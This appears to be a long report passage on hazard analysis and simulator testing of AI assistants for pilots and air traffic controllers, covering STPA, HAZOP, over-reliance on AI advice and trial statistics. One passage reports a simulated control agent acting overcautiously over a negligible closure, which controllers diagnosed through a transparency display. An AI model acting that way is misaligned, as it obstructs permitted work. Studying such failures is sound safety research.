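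The team used an STPA add-on for the engineering software Capella to draw a control structure focused on the interactions between the pilots and the assistant. It planned to explore different divisions of roles in simulations with pilots while using STPA to identify hazardous scenarios, and then to test a final concept in a high-fidelity simulator. Combining STPA with simulation makes sense because a scenario from STPA can become a simulator exercise, and a surprise in the simulator may show that the control structure is missing an interaction.

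When dos Reis and colleagues wrote the paper, the project was about halfway through. They still had to complete the details of the STPA analysis and combine it with the work on scenarios. They also expected to evaluate by the end of the project how well the method fitted into engineering work. The paper prints the control structure but no unsafe control actions. It presents as a hypothesis the idea that STPA can support the design and also provide material for certification. (The cover gives July 2026 as the publication date, but the text describes the project as it stood in 2024.)

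Later accounts add little about the STPA work. One of HAIKU's requirements concerns whether users take part in hazard studies ("e.g., HAZOP, STPA, FRAM"), and Kirwan's 2025 answer mentions only HAZOPs for COMBI and the other two assistants. CORDIS lists a second validation report covering the final concepts, but the report's short description does not mention STPA. It is therefore still unclear whether STPA found problems that the COMBI team would otherwise have missed.

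### When pilot and AI control the same thing

Ordinary STPA examines one control action at a time. This can be a problem when two controllers act on the same process, because actions that are sensible individually may be dangerous in combination. For instance, if two aircraft are on course to collide, either could safely climb, but not both.

Kopeikin and colleagues therefore extended the method to look for unsafe *combinations* of control actions. EASA's example of a descent, with the AI system managing the speed and the pilot the attitude, shows why this matters for assistants. Suppose the aircraft is slightly too fast. The AI can extend the airbrakes, but the pilot also affects the speed by raising the nose:

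| | AI leaves the airbrakes in | AI extends the airbrakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilot holds the nose steady** | Speed stays too high | Speed falls as intended |
| **Pilot raises the nose** | Speed falls as intended | Speed may fall too low |

Two of the four combinations are unsafe. Either the pilot and the AI both make the correction, or each leaves it to the other. An analyst using ordinary STPA could find the same problems by including the other party's action in the context. The extension has the advantage of requiring the analyst to consider every combination, so they do not need to think of the right context.

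The number of combinations grows quickly. Each action is either performed or not, so two controllers with two actions each have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and three controllers with four actions each have 2¹² = 4,096. Kopeikin and colleagues also consider the order in which actions start and end, which adds eight cases for two controllers and two actions. They developed an algorithm to keep the numbers manageable and automate part of the search.

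The analyst goes through nine features of shared control to explain how an unsafe combination might arise. They include whether the parties understand the situation in the same way, whether both have authority over the same action and whether authority can pass from one to the other. For the descent, the analyst might consider what happens if the pilot takes back control of the speed just as the AI starts to correct it. The extension suits EASA's category 2B well but probably adds less for a 2A system such as ISA.

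Kopeikin and colleagues also classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature and found more complex interactions in systems not yet in service than in those in service. They warn that the sample does not represent all systems, so it supports the modest claim that designers want machines to work with people in more complicated ways.

Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, developed the extension into a full method called STPA-Teaming. He applied it to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of danger that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed, though the abstract does not give the number. The result is encouraging, but a second analysis of any system is likely to find something new, and Kopeikin was testing his own method. A more convincing test would have different analysts apply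 the old and new methods without seeing each other's results.

### Comparing SHELL, HAZOP and STPA

The comparison below follows mostly from how the three methods work, since HAIKU has not published measurements of their relative performance.

| | SHELL | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | Blueprint and four kinds of element | Blueprint and a list of guidewords | Losses, hazards and a control structure |
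| **Effort** | Low; the team decides how many cases to draw | Moderate; grows with steps and guidewords | Probably highest; the team has to build a model and explain each unsafe action |
| **Coverage** | Good for procedures, surroundings and handovers | Good for missing, late or wrong steps | Good for unsafe interactions between parts that work |
| **Likely gaps** | Wrong advice; several disturbances at once | Combinations of deviations; steps missing from the blueprint | Parties missing from the control structure |
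| **Dependence on the team** | Very high, because the team has to invent the disturbances | High, although the guidewords help | High for the model and the contexts, lower for the search |

Kirwan calls HAZOP "arguably less structured" than STPA but still insightful and comparatively agile. This seems fair, because a controller already understands a guideword such as "late" and can contribute to a HAZOP within minutes, whereas STPA's control structure needs some explanation.

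The estimate of one to five days may not apply to STPA. Kirwan and colleagues made it after applying their approach to ISA and one cockpit assistant, and their published examples come from SHELL. COMBI's STPA was still unfinished at about the same time, although this may reflect the project's schedule more than the work involved.

STPA is more structured than HAZOP, but its results still depend on the team. For example, if the team leaves air traffic control out of COMBI's control structure, the analysis will miss what happens when a controller refuses the route to the chosen airport, however thorough the later steps are. HAZOP can miss the same case if the blueprint doesn't include a step for requesting a new route.

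The best evidence would come from using two methods on the same assistant and publishing both sets of results. HAIKU's teams ran both HAZOP and SHELL on ISA, and COMBI had a HAZOP as well as the unfinished STPA. But the published papers do not give the number of problems each method found or the number found by both.

Researchers in other fields have compared some of the methods. Teikari (2014), in a report for the Finnish research centre VTT, compared HAZOP and STPA with two older techniques for nuclear control systems. Peper (2017), in *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety*, compared STPA with another approach to automation at work. The *STPA Handbook* refers to many comparisons with HAZOP and other traditional methods in arguing for STPA. These comparisons are relevant but provide no figures for an assistant such as ISA, and the handbook was written by people with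 an interest in STPA's success.

A fair trial would have to separate the method from the people using it. Two teams of similar experience could each examine two assistants:

| | ISA | COMBI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A** | HAZOP | STPA |
| **Team B** | STPA | HAZOP |

If the team using STPA found more problems each time, the method would be a better explanation than the team's skill. Independent judges would also need to rate how serious the problems were, because 30 minor ones may matter less than 10 that could lead to an accident. The organisers should record the hours each team spent, because a method that finds a quarter more problems in four times the time may be a poor choice for an early prototype but a good one for a system close to service.

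Until somebody runs such a trial, it seems sensible to combine the methods according to what the assistant can do. A team could start with a HAZOP of the blueprint, because it has already drawn the blueprint and its operational users can follow it. SHELL would then help the team examine matters outside the individual steps, such as handovers and unexpected traffic. The team could reserve STPA for the parts where control is shared or ambiguous, such as ISA's rule about silence, and use the teaming extension if tasks can move between the person and the AI.

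Other projects have also combined methods. The *SUCCESS Final Technical Report* describes a project that adapted both HAZOP and STPA for groups of interacting systems on an industrial site. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) combines a hierarchical task analysis with a HAZOP, then uses a table of failure modes and a risk matrix to rank the results. The paper demonstrates this sequence only on a simulated assembly workstation, so it is a plausible but untested plan for HAIKU's teams.

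The ranking is worth adopting because a thorough search can produce more problems than a project can fix. Another VTT guide, Berger (2024), uses a "risk priority number" to pick out the most critical STPA results. This number is usually the product of three ratings from 1 to 10, for how severe a problem is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Suppose COMBI's recommendation of a closed airport scores 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 5 for detection, while a distracting but harmless flicker on the display scores 3, 6 and 5. Both products are 90, so a team ranking problems by this number alone would give the two equal priority. The team should therefore look at the severity ratings separately before deciding what to fix.

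## AI errors and human over-reliance

In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan asks for two models that hazard analysts still lack, one of how an AI system fails and one of how people and AI fail together. He points out that existing lists of AI errors are generic, while an analyst needs to know which errors are likely for a particular type of model, given its data and its job. He calls user "complacency" a catch-all term and says nobody can yet predict from a design when it will occur. He asks how anyone could certify a safety-critical system if the AI can fail and its users are likely to be complacent.

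### Errors an analyst can already list

The examples below use invented figures for ISA, whose suggested order depends on predicted landing times.

ISA's model may receive inputs outside its training data. Suppose the fastest approach in that data was 150 knots and a military jet arrives at 180. If ISA uses decision trees, as Venditti and colleagues' account implies, rather than the neural network that Kirwan describes, it cannot extrapolate beyond its training data and would treat the jet much like an aircraft at 150 knots. From five nautical miles out, it would predict a landing in about 120 seconds, when the jet needs only 100. The prediction would look normal on the controller's strip, and the only clue to the error would be the jet's speed on the radar.

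Rare combinations of conditions are harder to spot because each condition is familiar. If an unusual wind occurs on 2 per cent of landings, a certain aircraft type on 3 per cent and a certain approach path on 5 per cent, and the three are independent, they coincide on 3 landings in 100,000. A database of 50,000 landings would contain one or two examples. Neither the controller nor a program that checked each input separately would find anything odd.

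Biased data produces systematic errors. A model that learned mostly from airline jets may consistently misjudge propeller aircraft, and an attentive controller could learn to allow for this. Data can also go out of date. If the airport closes a runway exit, each landing aircraft stays on the runway longer, and ISA keeps offering gaps that are now too short. Developers cannot always solve the problem by collecting more data. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) points out that airlines and other companies keep much of their data private for commercial reasons, and that synthetic substitutes may distort real operational experience.

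Misplaced confidence means that a system presents a doubtful output as firm. ISA's sequence number looks the same whether the chosen order beat the next best by a minute or a second. A percentage beside the number would help only if the developers had calibrated it, so that suggestions marked "90 per cent" were right about 90 per cent of the time. Even then, the calibration might not hold for the military jet, since the developers would have checked it on ordinary traffic.

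Finally, retraining can change a model's errors. Suppose the old model is wrong by 12 seconds on average for every type of aircraft. The new one is wrong by 9 seconds for jets, which make up 95 per cent of the traffic, and by 25 for propeller aircraft. The overall average falls to 9.8 seconds, so the developers report an improvement, although the error for propeller aircraft has doubled. Because the screen looks the same, controllers who had learned to allow for the old model's errors now make the wrong allowances. Regulators limit this risk by separating "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* attributes this distinction to the US regulator. Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* that any change to a frozen neural network reopens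 its whole qualification.

ISA's developers could turn this list into the model Kirwan wants by publishing the prediction error for each combination of aircraft type, wind and traffic, and marking the combinations with too few landings to judge. A HAZOP team could then concentrate on those combinations.

### Over-reliance and disuse

Over-reliance is accepting an automated output without checking it as much as its reliability warrants. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error that result. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as clearing a KLM flight into a gap that does not exist. An error of omission is missing a problem the aid did not flag, such as a training aircraft with no strip.

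Even a diligent controller can come to over-rely on AI. If ISA changes the order 30 times a day and is right 99 per cent of the time, a controller meets a wrong order about once every three days, and 99 checks in every 100 confirm what the screen already showed. As the model improves, checks find errors even less often. Kirwan describes research by Raja Parasuraman in which people stopped cross-checking automation and overlooked contrary evidence, a state summed up as "looking but not seeing". It affected both experienced and new users, and training did not easily cure it. Kirwan adds that future pilots who have never flown without AI will have no earlier experience to compare its advice with.

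Disuse is the opposite problem, in which people ignore an aid that would have helped them, often because it has given too many false alarms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. The 1,592 members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9 per cent of trials. In both groups, people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment did not cover errors of omission, but it suggests that designers who only warn users against trusting the AI may lead them to reject correct advice even more often.

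### Two experiments in which pilots received poor advice

Aviation researchers studied over-reliance on computers long before machine learning reached the cockpit. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four situations in which they might have to change their route. Ten pilots sketched routes themselves, and the computer calculated fuel and times. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

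In the third situation, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced scattered thunderstorms. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and, with its default limits, proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow together. One of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically. In NASA's report on the study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The ratio is accurate, but with groups this small, a difference at least that large in that direction would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

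Nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion examined more than one kind of route in detail, more than in either other group. This group would therefore have scored best in a log that recorded only whether pilots had looked at alternatives. But several of them worked out a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and accepted the computer's route by default without examining its risks as closely. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

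Pilots working without suggestions also sometimes chose worse routes. In another situation, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south around a storm, into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel. All but one of the other 20 pilots took the better northern route.

A more recent experiment, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024), used a task close to COMBI's. It put 32 professional pilots from four German airlines in a simulated Airbus A320 with one of four versions of a diversion aid. The first version showed a table of airports without advice. The second recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third gave no recommendations but highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, and the fourth combined the highlights with recommendations.

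In the test with poor advice, Hamburg airport closed an hour before landing and the aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, without considering traffic. Other flights bound for Hamburg would also be diverting there, and Hanover had filled up in the real event that inspired the scenario. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI ignored anything missing from the table, and the pilots were under no time pressure.

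| Version of the aid | Chose Hanover | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Highlights and recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Only the rise from one pilot to six is statistically significant. The last column is closest to a detection rate, and it changes less. Two of the pilots without advice avoided Hanover because they preferred Berlin, without noticing the problem. The recommendation seems to have done harm partly by drawing attention to an airport that these pilots might never have considered seriously. Both pilots who spotted the problem despite seeing only recommendations had first set the advice aside and thought the situation through themselves.

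The aid's highlights also caused problems. It marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the wetness harmless. One said that red "doesn't look so good". Pilots who asked also learned that Hanover was one of the airline's preferred airports, so the AI was not the only influence on their choice.

Another scenario shows why such experiments need a group without advice. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, the aid recommended Casablanca, which four pilots in an earlier discussion had said they would avoid. Of the 32 pilots in the experiment, 31 chose it. Seven of the eight pilots without advice were among them, and they chose it because it was ten minutes closer. Without that group, the result would have looked like widespread over-reliance on the aid.

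The aid used a hand-tuned scoring formula rather than machine learning, and Layton and colleagues' computer was older still. Both experiments therefore concern how pilots respond to plausible but incomplete advice, whatever produces it. They don't measure how often a modern AI system would give such advice.

### What helps people notice a wrong answer

Evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI is mixed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reviews experiments in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent and relied on it more, even when it was wrong. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

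ISA's current explanation, that the take-off window is too short, would sound just as plausible if the prediction behind it were wrong. A controller could more easily check a specific statement such as "British Airways lands in 150 seconds". If the radar shows the aircraft about 4.3 nautical miles out at 140 knots, it will land in roughly 110 seconds, and an experienced controller would probably sense the discrepancy without calculating it.

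In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers used information of this kind as they watched AI agents control a simulated sector on a display that marked the aircraft each agent was taking into account. One agent was reacting to an aircraft that was catching up with another at 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". The display helped the controllers diagnose the agent as overcautious. These were exploratory sessions in which controllers thought aloud, so they show that controllers can find such an error when looking for one. A controller handling live traffic may not have the attention to spare. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) reserves its step-by-step replay of an agent's decisions for training and validation, because so much detail would burden controllers in routine work.

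*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. The task was far from aviation, but the result favours showing the controller the predicted landing time over a confidence percentage alone.

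Access to raw data was not enough in either flight experiment. Layton and colleagues' pilots could all call up the weather maps, and Zhang's could all open the runway data and weather reports for each airport. But the aid did not show the traffic at Hanover, which was the fact that mattered there, and pilots had to think to ask for it. Kirwan proposes a safety overview "unfiltered by AI", a sensible precaution that will help a crew only if something prompts them to consult it. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when each correction took extra work.

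Making people think first has better support. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on wrong advice when they have to decide before seeing it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that questions posed by the AI significantly improved how well people told good suggestions from bad ones, while written explanations made no significant difference. COMBI's display could ask the crew what else might affect the airport before it accepted their choice. A question about other diverted traffic might have kept some of the pilots from choosing Hanover, but crews would soon stop reading the question if it were the same on every flight.

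Training on AI errors depends on feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments, outside aviation, in which people adjusted to an adviser's quality only if they learned the right answers. Without those answers, an AI model that had always been wrong persuaded them as much as one that had always been right. An instructor should therefore include wrong advice in simulator sessions and afterwards show trainees which advice was wrong and what they could have noticed. Merely telling them that the AI can fail resembles the warning Zhang's pilots had already received.

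Users get this feedback unevenly in daily work. A controller soon finds out if ISA offers a gap that is too short, but never sees the take-off that could have happened if ISA wrongly holds KLM back. A COMBI crew will rarely learn whether another airport would have been better. Unless they are debriefed, users may trust an assistant more after months of experience but be no better at judging it.

### Why oversight needs a measured detection rate

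Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call keeping a person "in the loop" the typical "safety valve" for an aid that may fail in situations its designers did not foresee. In a safety calculation, the person becomes a second barrier:

> chance that a wrong suggestion takes effect = chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the person misses it, *given that the AI is wrong*

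An analyst could easily overlook the condition at the end and take the second figure from records of how often people make the same mistake unaided. In the Hanover scenario, that figure would be one in eight, but the pilots who saw recommendations made the mistake six times in eight. The analyst would overstate the protection sixfold, although the true factor is very uncertain with so few pilots.

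Averages can mislead even when both figures come from trials with the assistant. Suppose that 10 per cent of ISA's suggestions come in busy periods:

| | Suggestions that are wrong | Wrong suggestions that controllers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet periods | 0.1% | 5% |
| Busy periods | 1% | 50% |
| Average over all suggestions | 0.19% | 9.5% |

In an invented example, multiplying the AI's average error rate by the average rate at which the controller misses those errors gives 18 undetected errors in 100,000 suggestions. Calculating the quiet and busy periods separately gives about 55, because the AI and the controller tend to fail at the same times. In practice, heavy and unusual traffic could plausibly affect both the AI and the controller.

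In James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, an accident happens only when the holes in several barriers line up. Kirwan uses the model to argue that AI could make the barriers less independent, so that a system has fewer of them than it appears to have. A psychological reason, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES, 2025), is that people anchor on the AI's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it.

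An applicant should not count human oversight as an independent safeguard without measuring how often people catch this system's errors while using it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes as a vague recognition of human fallibility. Meeting this legal duty does not replace the measurement, because a controller can be aware of automation bias and still not know which of the system's suggestions are wrong.

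Measuring how well controllers detect AI errors is difficult because good systems seldom fail. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that controllers catch at least 90 per cent of wrong orders, a team needs 29 independent cases without a miss. If ISA made 30 suggestions a day and one in 1,000 was wrong, 29 errors would take more than two and a half years to occur at one desk. The team therefore has to plant errors in a simulator, but controllers who see five wrong orders in an afternoon will start looking for more, and will probably perform better than they would in service. Kirwan suggests simulations lasting months, in which errors could be rarer and habits could form, but few prototype projects could afford them.

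### Replies to the argument

Laboratory studies may exaggerate over-reliance on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did work that matched their real jobs. This is a good reason to distrust percentages from other fields, but the pilots who chose Hanover were professionals doing a familiar task. Both points strengthen the case for measuring each assistant with its own users.

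Imperfect oversight is still worth having. Two of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations avoided Hanover because of the traffic, whereas an automatic system would have sent all eight there. People and machines can also compensate for each other's weaknesses, as the headwinds in Layton and colleagues' study suggest. The argument is for limiting how much protection from human oversight should be credited in the safety calculation, not for removing the person.

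Designers can also make the check more independent. A simple program could divide each aircraft's distance by its speed and warn the controller if the result differed from ISA's prediction by more than 15 seconds. It would catch the military jet case and, unlike a person, would not get tired. But it would miss any error in the radar data that both programs use, and controllers might come to treat the absence of a warning as approval. For a diversion, the crew could name their preferred airport before COMBI shows its list, though this would use up some of the time COMBI saves. A controller could hardly make an independent choice first for every change of order.

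The remaining option is to limit the conditions in which the AI operates. Bello and colleagues explain that developers define an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they built and tested the AI component. Developers could configure ISA not to sequence any aircraft faster than those in its training data, and to show the controller the reason. Such limits work well for single unusual inputs, but a rare combination of inputs can pass if each one is within its own limit. The limits may also make the assistant unavailable when traffic is hardest to manage, so controllers have to stay in practice at working without it.

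Limiting ISA according to the consequences of its errors may help more. If ISA could not change the order once KLM had lined up on the runway, most of the wrong suggestions that controllers missed would cause a delay instead of a go-around. The safety calculation might then require controllers to catch only half of ISA's errors, and a team could support that catch rate with 5 planted errors instead of 29, provided controllers caught them all.

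## Simulator trials and the evidence for the process

The first three stages of HAIKU's process produce predictions, for example that a controller may keep using ISA's runway order after the connection to the display fails. In the fourth stage, licensed pilots or controllers use the assistant in a simulator, so the team can check these predictions. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* points out that there is no simple measure of how easily a crew can make sense of an abnormal event. Kirwan therefore considers realistic simulation arguably the best test of a design, when combined with measures of situation awareness and safety and a debriefing.

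### Turning the lost connection into a test

Under the illustrative requirement for a lost connection, the display marks ISA's sequence numbers as out of date after three seconds and removes them after 30. The test, also illustrative, checks whether controllers notice the marking before they act on the outdated sequence.

The team first has to decide when the connection fails. In light traffic the old order may stay correct for several minutes, so a controller who never noticed the fault would still do everything right. The experimenter therefore cuts the connection just before the British Airways flight speeds up:

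| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The experimenter cuts the connection |
| 3 s | The display marks the numbers as out of date |
| 20 s | British Airways speeds up, but the strips still show KLM going first |
| 30 s | The display removes the numbers |
| 60 s | KLM reports ready for take-off, and the gap is now too short |

Before the first session, the team writes down what counts as success:

> The controller reports the fault or visibly stops using ISA's numbers before the display removes them at 30 seconds, and does not clear KLM into the gap.

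The time limit expires before the numbers disappear because the team is testing whether the marking works, and a blank strip is easier to notice than a marked one. Setting the limit in advance also prevents the team from deciding later that a slow response was good enough.

Controllers should learn in training that the connection can fail, as they would before using ISA in service, but they should not be told that it will fail in the trial session. Duchevet, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *FOCUS*, similarly described two flights to pilots without mentioning the emergencies. A few ordinary sessions should come first, so that the controller gets used to relying on ISA. Each controller provides only one observation, because anyone who has seen the connection fail will watch for it to happen again.

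| Measure | How to obtain it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An observer notes the first remark or action on a list agreed beforehand | Counting a glance at the strip as detection |
| Response time | Logs and radio recordings show the time from the marking to the response | Leaving out controllers who never respond, which improves the average |
| Workload | Controllers rate it after this run and after an equally busy run without a failure | Blaming the failure for the effect of heavy traffic |
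| Situation awareness | The experimenter pauses the run and asks for the runway order | Pausing so early that the question reveals the fault |
| Safety outcome | The simulator records the gap between the two aircraft and any go-around | Treating a lucky escape as a success |

Two of these measures conflict. If the experimenter pauses the run at 30 seconds to ask about the runway order, a controller who missed the marking will probably look again, and the safety outcome no longer shows what would have happened without the pause. The team could pause the run for only half of the controllers, but would then have fewer observations of each kind.

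Suppose that 12 controllers take the test without a pause. Nine notice the marking in time. Two miss it but see the fast British Airways aircraft on the radar and hold KLM back. The last one clears KLM, and British Airways has to go around. By safety outcome alone, 11 of the 12 succeeded, but the marking helped only nine. The other two relied on the radar, which they might have had less time to look at in heavier traffic.

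To find out whether the marking is an improvement, the team also needs a second group of controllers who face the same failure without it, relying only on the connection status that Venditti and colleagues describe on ISA's strips.

### What HAIKU's trials measured

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* shows that HAIKU had held a first validation session for all six use cases by the end of February 2024. For FOCUS, Duchevet and colleagues describe a trial in which five pilots each flew an Airbus A320 simulator alone after about 20 minutes of training. All five flew an approach during which lightning struck the aircraft and disconnected the automation. Three also had time for a take-off during which cargo broke loose and the nose pitched up sharply.

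This version of FOCUS highlighted instruments and was also meant to calm the pilot. A green light brightened and dimmed to pace the pilot's breathing, and a wrist device vibrated 60 times a minute to imitate a slow heartbeat. The prototype could not yet detect startle, so the experimenters simulated the detection, a technique known as "Wizard of Oz". The trial therefore did not test whether FOCUS would detect a startled pilot or interrupt one who was coping well.

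The lightning startled the pilots as intended. On average they rated their startle at 7.0 out of 10 and their surprise at 7.6, and body sensors and video of their faces confirmed the reaction. The results for the assistant itself are ratings and comments. The pilots thought they had kept good situation awareness, and they rated the highlighting 3.85 out of 5 on average. One had missed a change in speed until FOCUS drew his attention to it. Another thought he would have checked the same instruments anyway, but said FOCUS saved him time. Nobody noticed the vibrations during the exercise, and some pilots found it hard to think about breathing while dealing with the failed automation.

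The pilots were unsure whether FOCUS achieved its main purpose of limiting the harmful effects of startle. Duchevet and colleagues give no times for regaining control and describe no comparison flights without the assistant, so their results cannot show whether it did.

The trial also included an unplanned AI failure. The eye-tracking system repeatedly failed to register that pilots were looking at the heading and at the aircraft's sideways position relative to the runway, so the red boxes around these stayed on. Pilots found the boxes overwhelming and became confused about which instrument to look at first. This error was fairly easy to recognise because pilots know where they are looking, but a crew has no such direct way to tell that COMBI has recommended the wrong airport.

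Kirwan later reported that two simulations with airline pilots showed that FOCUS helped startled pilots regain situation awareness and control quickly. This is a stronger claim than the first five pilots were willing to make. It may be based on the second simulation, run after the designers had improved the assistant, but Kirwan's summary does not include response times or a comparison with unaided pilots.

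*Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* reports an early study of the diversion assistant in which six pilots evaluated three types of assistance. They did a cognitive walkthrough, going through a task step by step and considering what a user would understand and do at each point, and completed questionnaires about trust and usability. A study like this helps designers choose a concept but does not show whether crews make better decisions with it.

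COMBI saves roughly 11 to 14 minutes in the search for airports, but the crew still has to understand the options, check them and choose. If this took six minutes, the saving would fall to roughly five to eight. A trial would need to time the whole decision and have independent experts judge the chosen airport.

ISA's first trials led to changes in the interface. Besides the missed arrows, Kirwan and colleagues report that users found some levels of explanation unclear. Venditti and colleagues used simple prototypes in their early sessions and removed levels that controllers' feedback suggested were unnecessary. They planned to hold a final session with a more realistic prototype at the end of 2025, when they expected to have integrated ISA into Alicante's simulation system.

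The final results for all the assistants should be in HAIKU's second validation report. CORDIS lists that report among the project's public outputs, along with a validation framework with success criteria and metrics, so the project intended to collect more than opinions. *HAIKU*, a project page from DFKI, the German AI research centre that took part, promises "controlled experiments with high operational relevance". The first FOCUS trial was operationally relevant, but it had no comparison group, so it was not a controlled experiment.

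Participants' opinions are least reliable about trust. The requirements review recorded no over-trust, but its participants knew they were using prototypes and had no training in AI errors. Participants in the FOCUS, COMBI and ISA simulations said they would want specialised training. Someone who feels cautious may still accept wrong advice, as pilots did in the Hanover experiment.

A trial can measure trust more directly by comparing how often people accept correct and incorrect suggestions. A controller who accepts 95 per cent of the correct suggestions and 90 per cent of the incorrect ones is barely telling them apart. One who accepts 80 per cent of the correct suggestions and 20 per cent of the incorrect ones uses the assistant less but judges its suggestions much better.

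### What five or twelve participants can show

Small trials are good at revealing common problems. If a problem affects a proportion *p* of pilots, the chance that at least one of *n* pilots will encounter it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Pilots affected | Chance of seeing the problem with 5 pilots | With 12 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% |
| 1% | 5% | 11% |

One occurrence is enough to prove that a problem exists. ISA's developers did not need statistics to start thinking about more visible arrows.

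A trial in which nothing goes wrong is much harder to interpret. Suppose that 12 pilots each face one failure and all of them notice it. If pilots in general miss a proportion *p* of such failures, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹². The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

A perfect score from 12 pilots is therefore compatible with a miss rate as high as about 22 per cent. With a perfect score, this upper bound would be 45 per cent for five pilots and 13 per cent for 21, the number who tested a different cockpit assistant in 2025, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. One miss among 12 pilots raises the bound to 34 per cent, and three misses, as in the invented test of ISA's marking, raise it to 53 per cent.

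Testing each pilot several times helps less than it seems to. Five failures for each of 12 pilots make 60 observations, but a pilot who misses one failure is more likely to miss another. If the correlation between one pilot's results is 0.5, the 60 observations are worth about as much as 20 independent ones:

> effective number = 60 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 20

Even with no misses, the upper bound would be about 14 per cent.

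Averages from small groups are also uncertain. The five FOCUS pilots' startle ratings averaged 7.0 with a standard deviation of 3.06, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.2 to beyond the top of the ten-point scale. Flying experience varied even more, averaging 4,600 hours with a standard deviation of 5,672. A difference between two pilots could easily reflect their experience rather than anything about FOCUS.

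For many assistants, each participant can work both with and without the tool, which removes much of the variation between participants. A trial of FOCUS needs separate groups because a second lightning strike is less surprising than the first. Suppose unaided pilots take 20 seconds on average to regain control, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds. With six pilots in each group, FOCUS would have to save about 14 seconds for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To have the same chance of detecting a saving of 5 seconds, the trial would need about 40 pilots in each group.

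None of these calculations corrects for unrepresentative participants. The FOCUS pilots were all men, and volunteers for such trials may be more interested in new technology than their colleagues. The calculations also don't allow for the difference between a simulator session and months of ordinary work.

### The cost, validity and reliability of the process

Kirwan and colleagues estimate that each analysis takes one to five days. If a review team of four attends throughout, that is 4 to 20 person-days per analysis, or 12 to 60 for the requirements review, the blueprint and one resilience method together. Preparation and simulator time are additional. This effort seems reasonable for an assistant that may stay in service for decades, provided that findings such as the 27 FOCUS issues include some serious ones.

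Kirwan judged his requirements by whether they produced new insights and design improvements that convinced the project teams. He reports that they did, and that the teams found the approach straightforward. This is evidence that designers will accept the process, which matters because they will drop a method they dislike when a project gets busy. It is weaker evidence that the process is valid, meaning that it finds the problems that really occur, because a team can be pleased with its list of hazards and still have missed the worst one.

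Comparing the list with later events would be a better test. HAIKU's first trials cannot provide this comparison because the FOCUS review took place after the pilots had flown, and the ISA team referred to its first simulations in its answers. Nobody can separate the reviewers' predictions from their memories of the trials. This overlap follows from a sensible rule that operational users should try the concept before they help to review it.

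A later round of simulations could test the process more fairly if the team sealed its list of expected problems beforehand and observers who had not seen the list recorded what went wrong. If the list contained 20 problems and the observers recorded 10, of which 7 were on the list, the team would have anticipated 70 per cent of the observed problems. The other 13 predictions might be false alarms, or those problems might be too rare to appear in a small trial. A problem that affects one pilot in ten has a 59 per cent chance of not appearing in a trial with five pilots.

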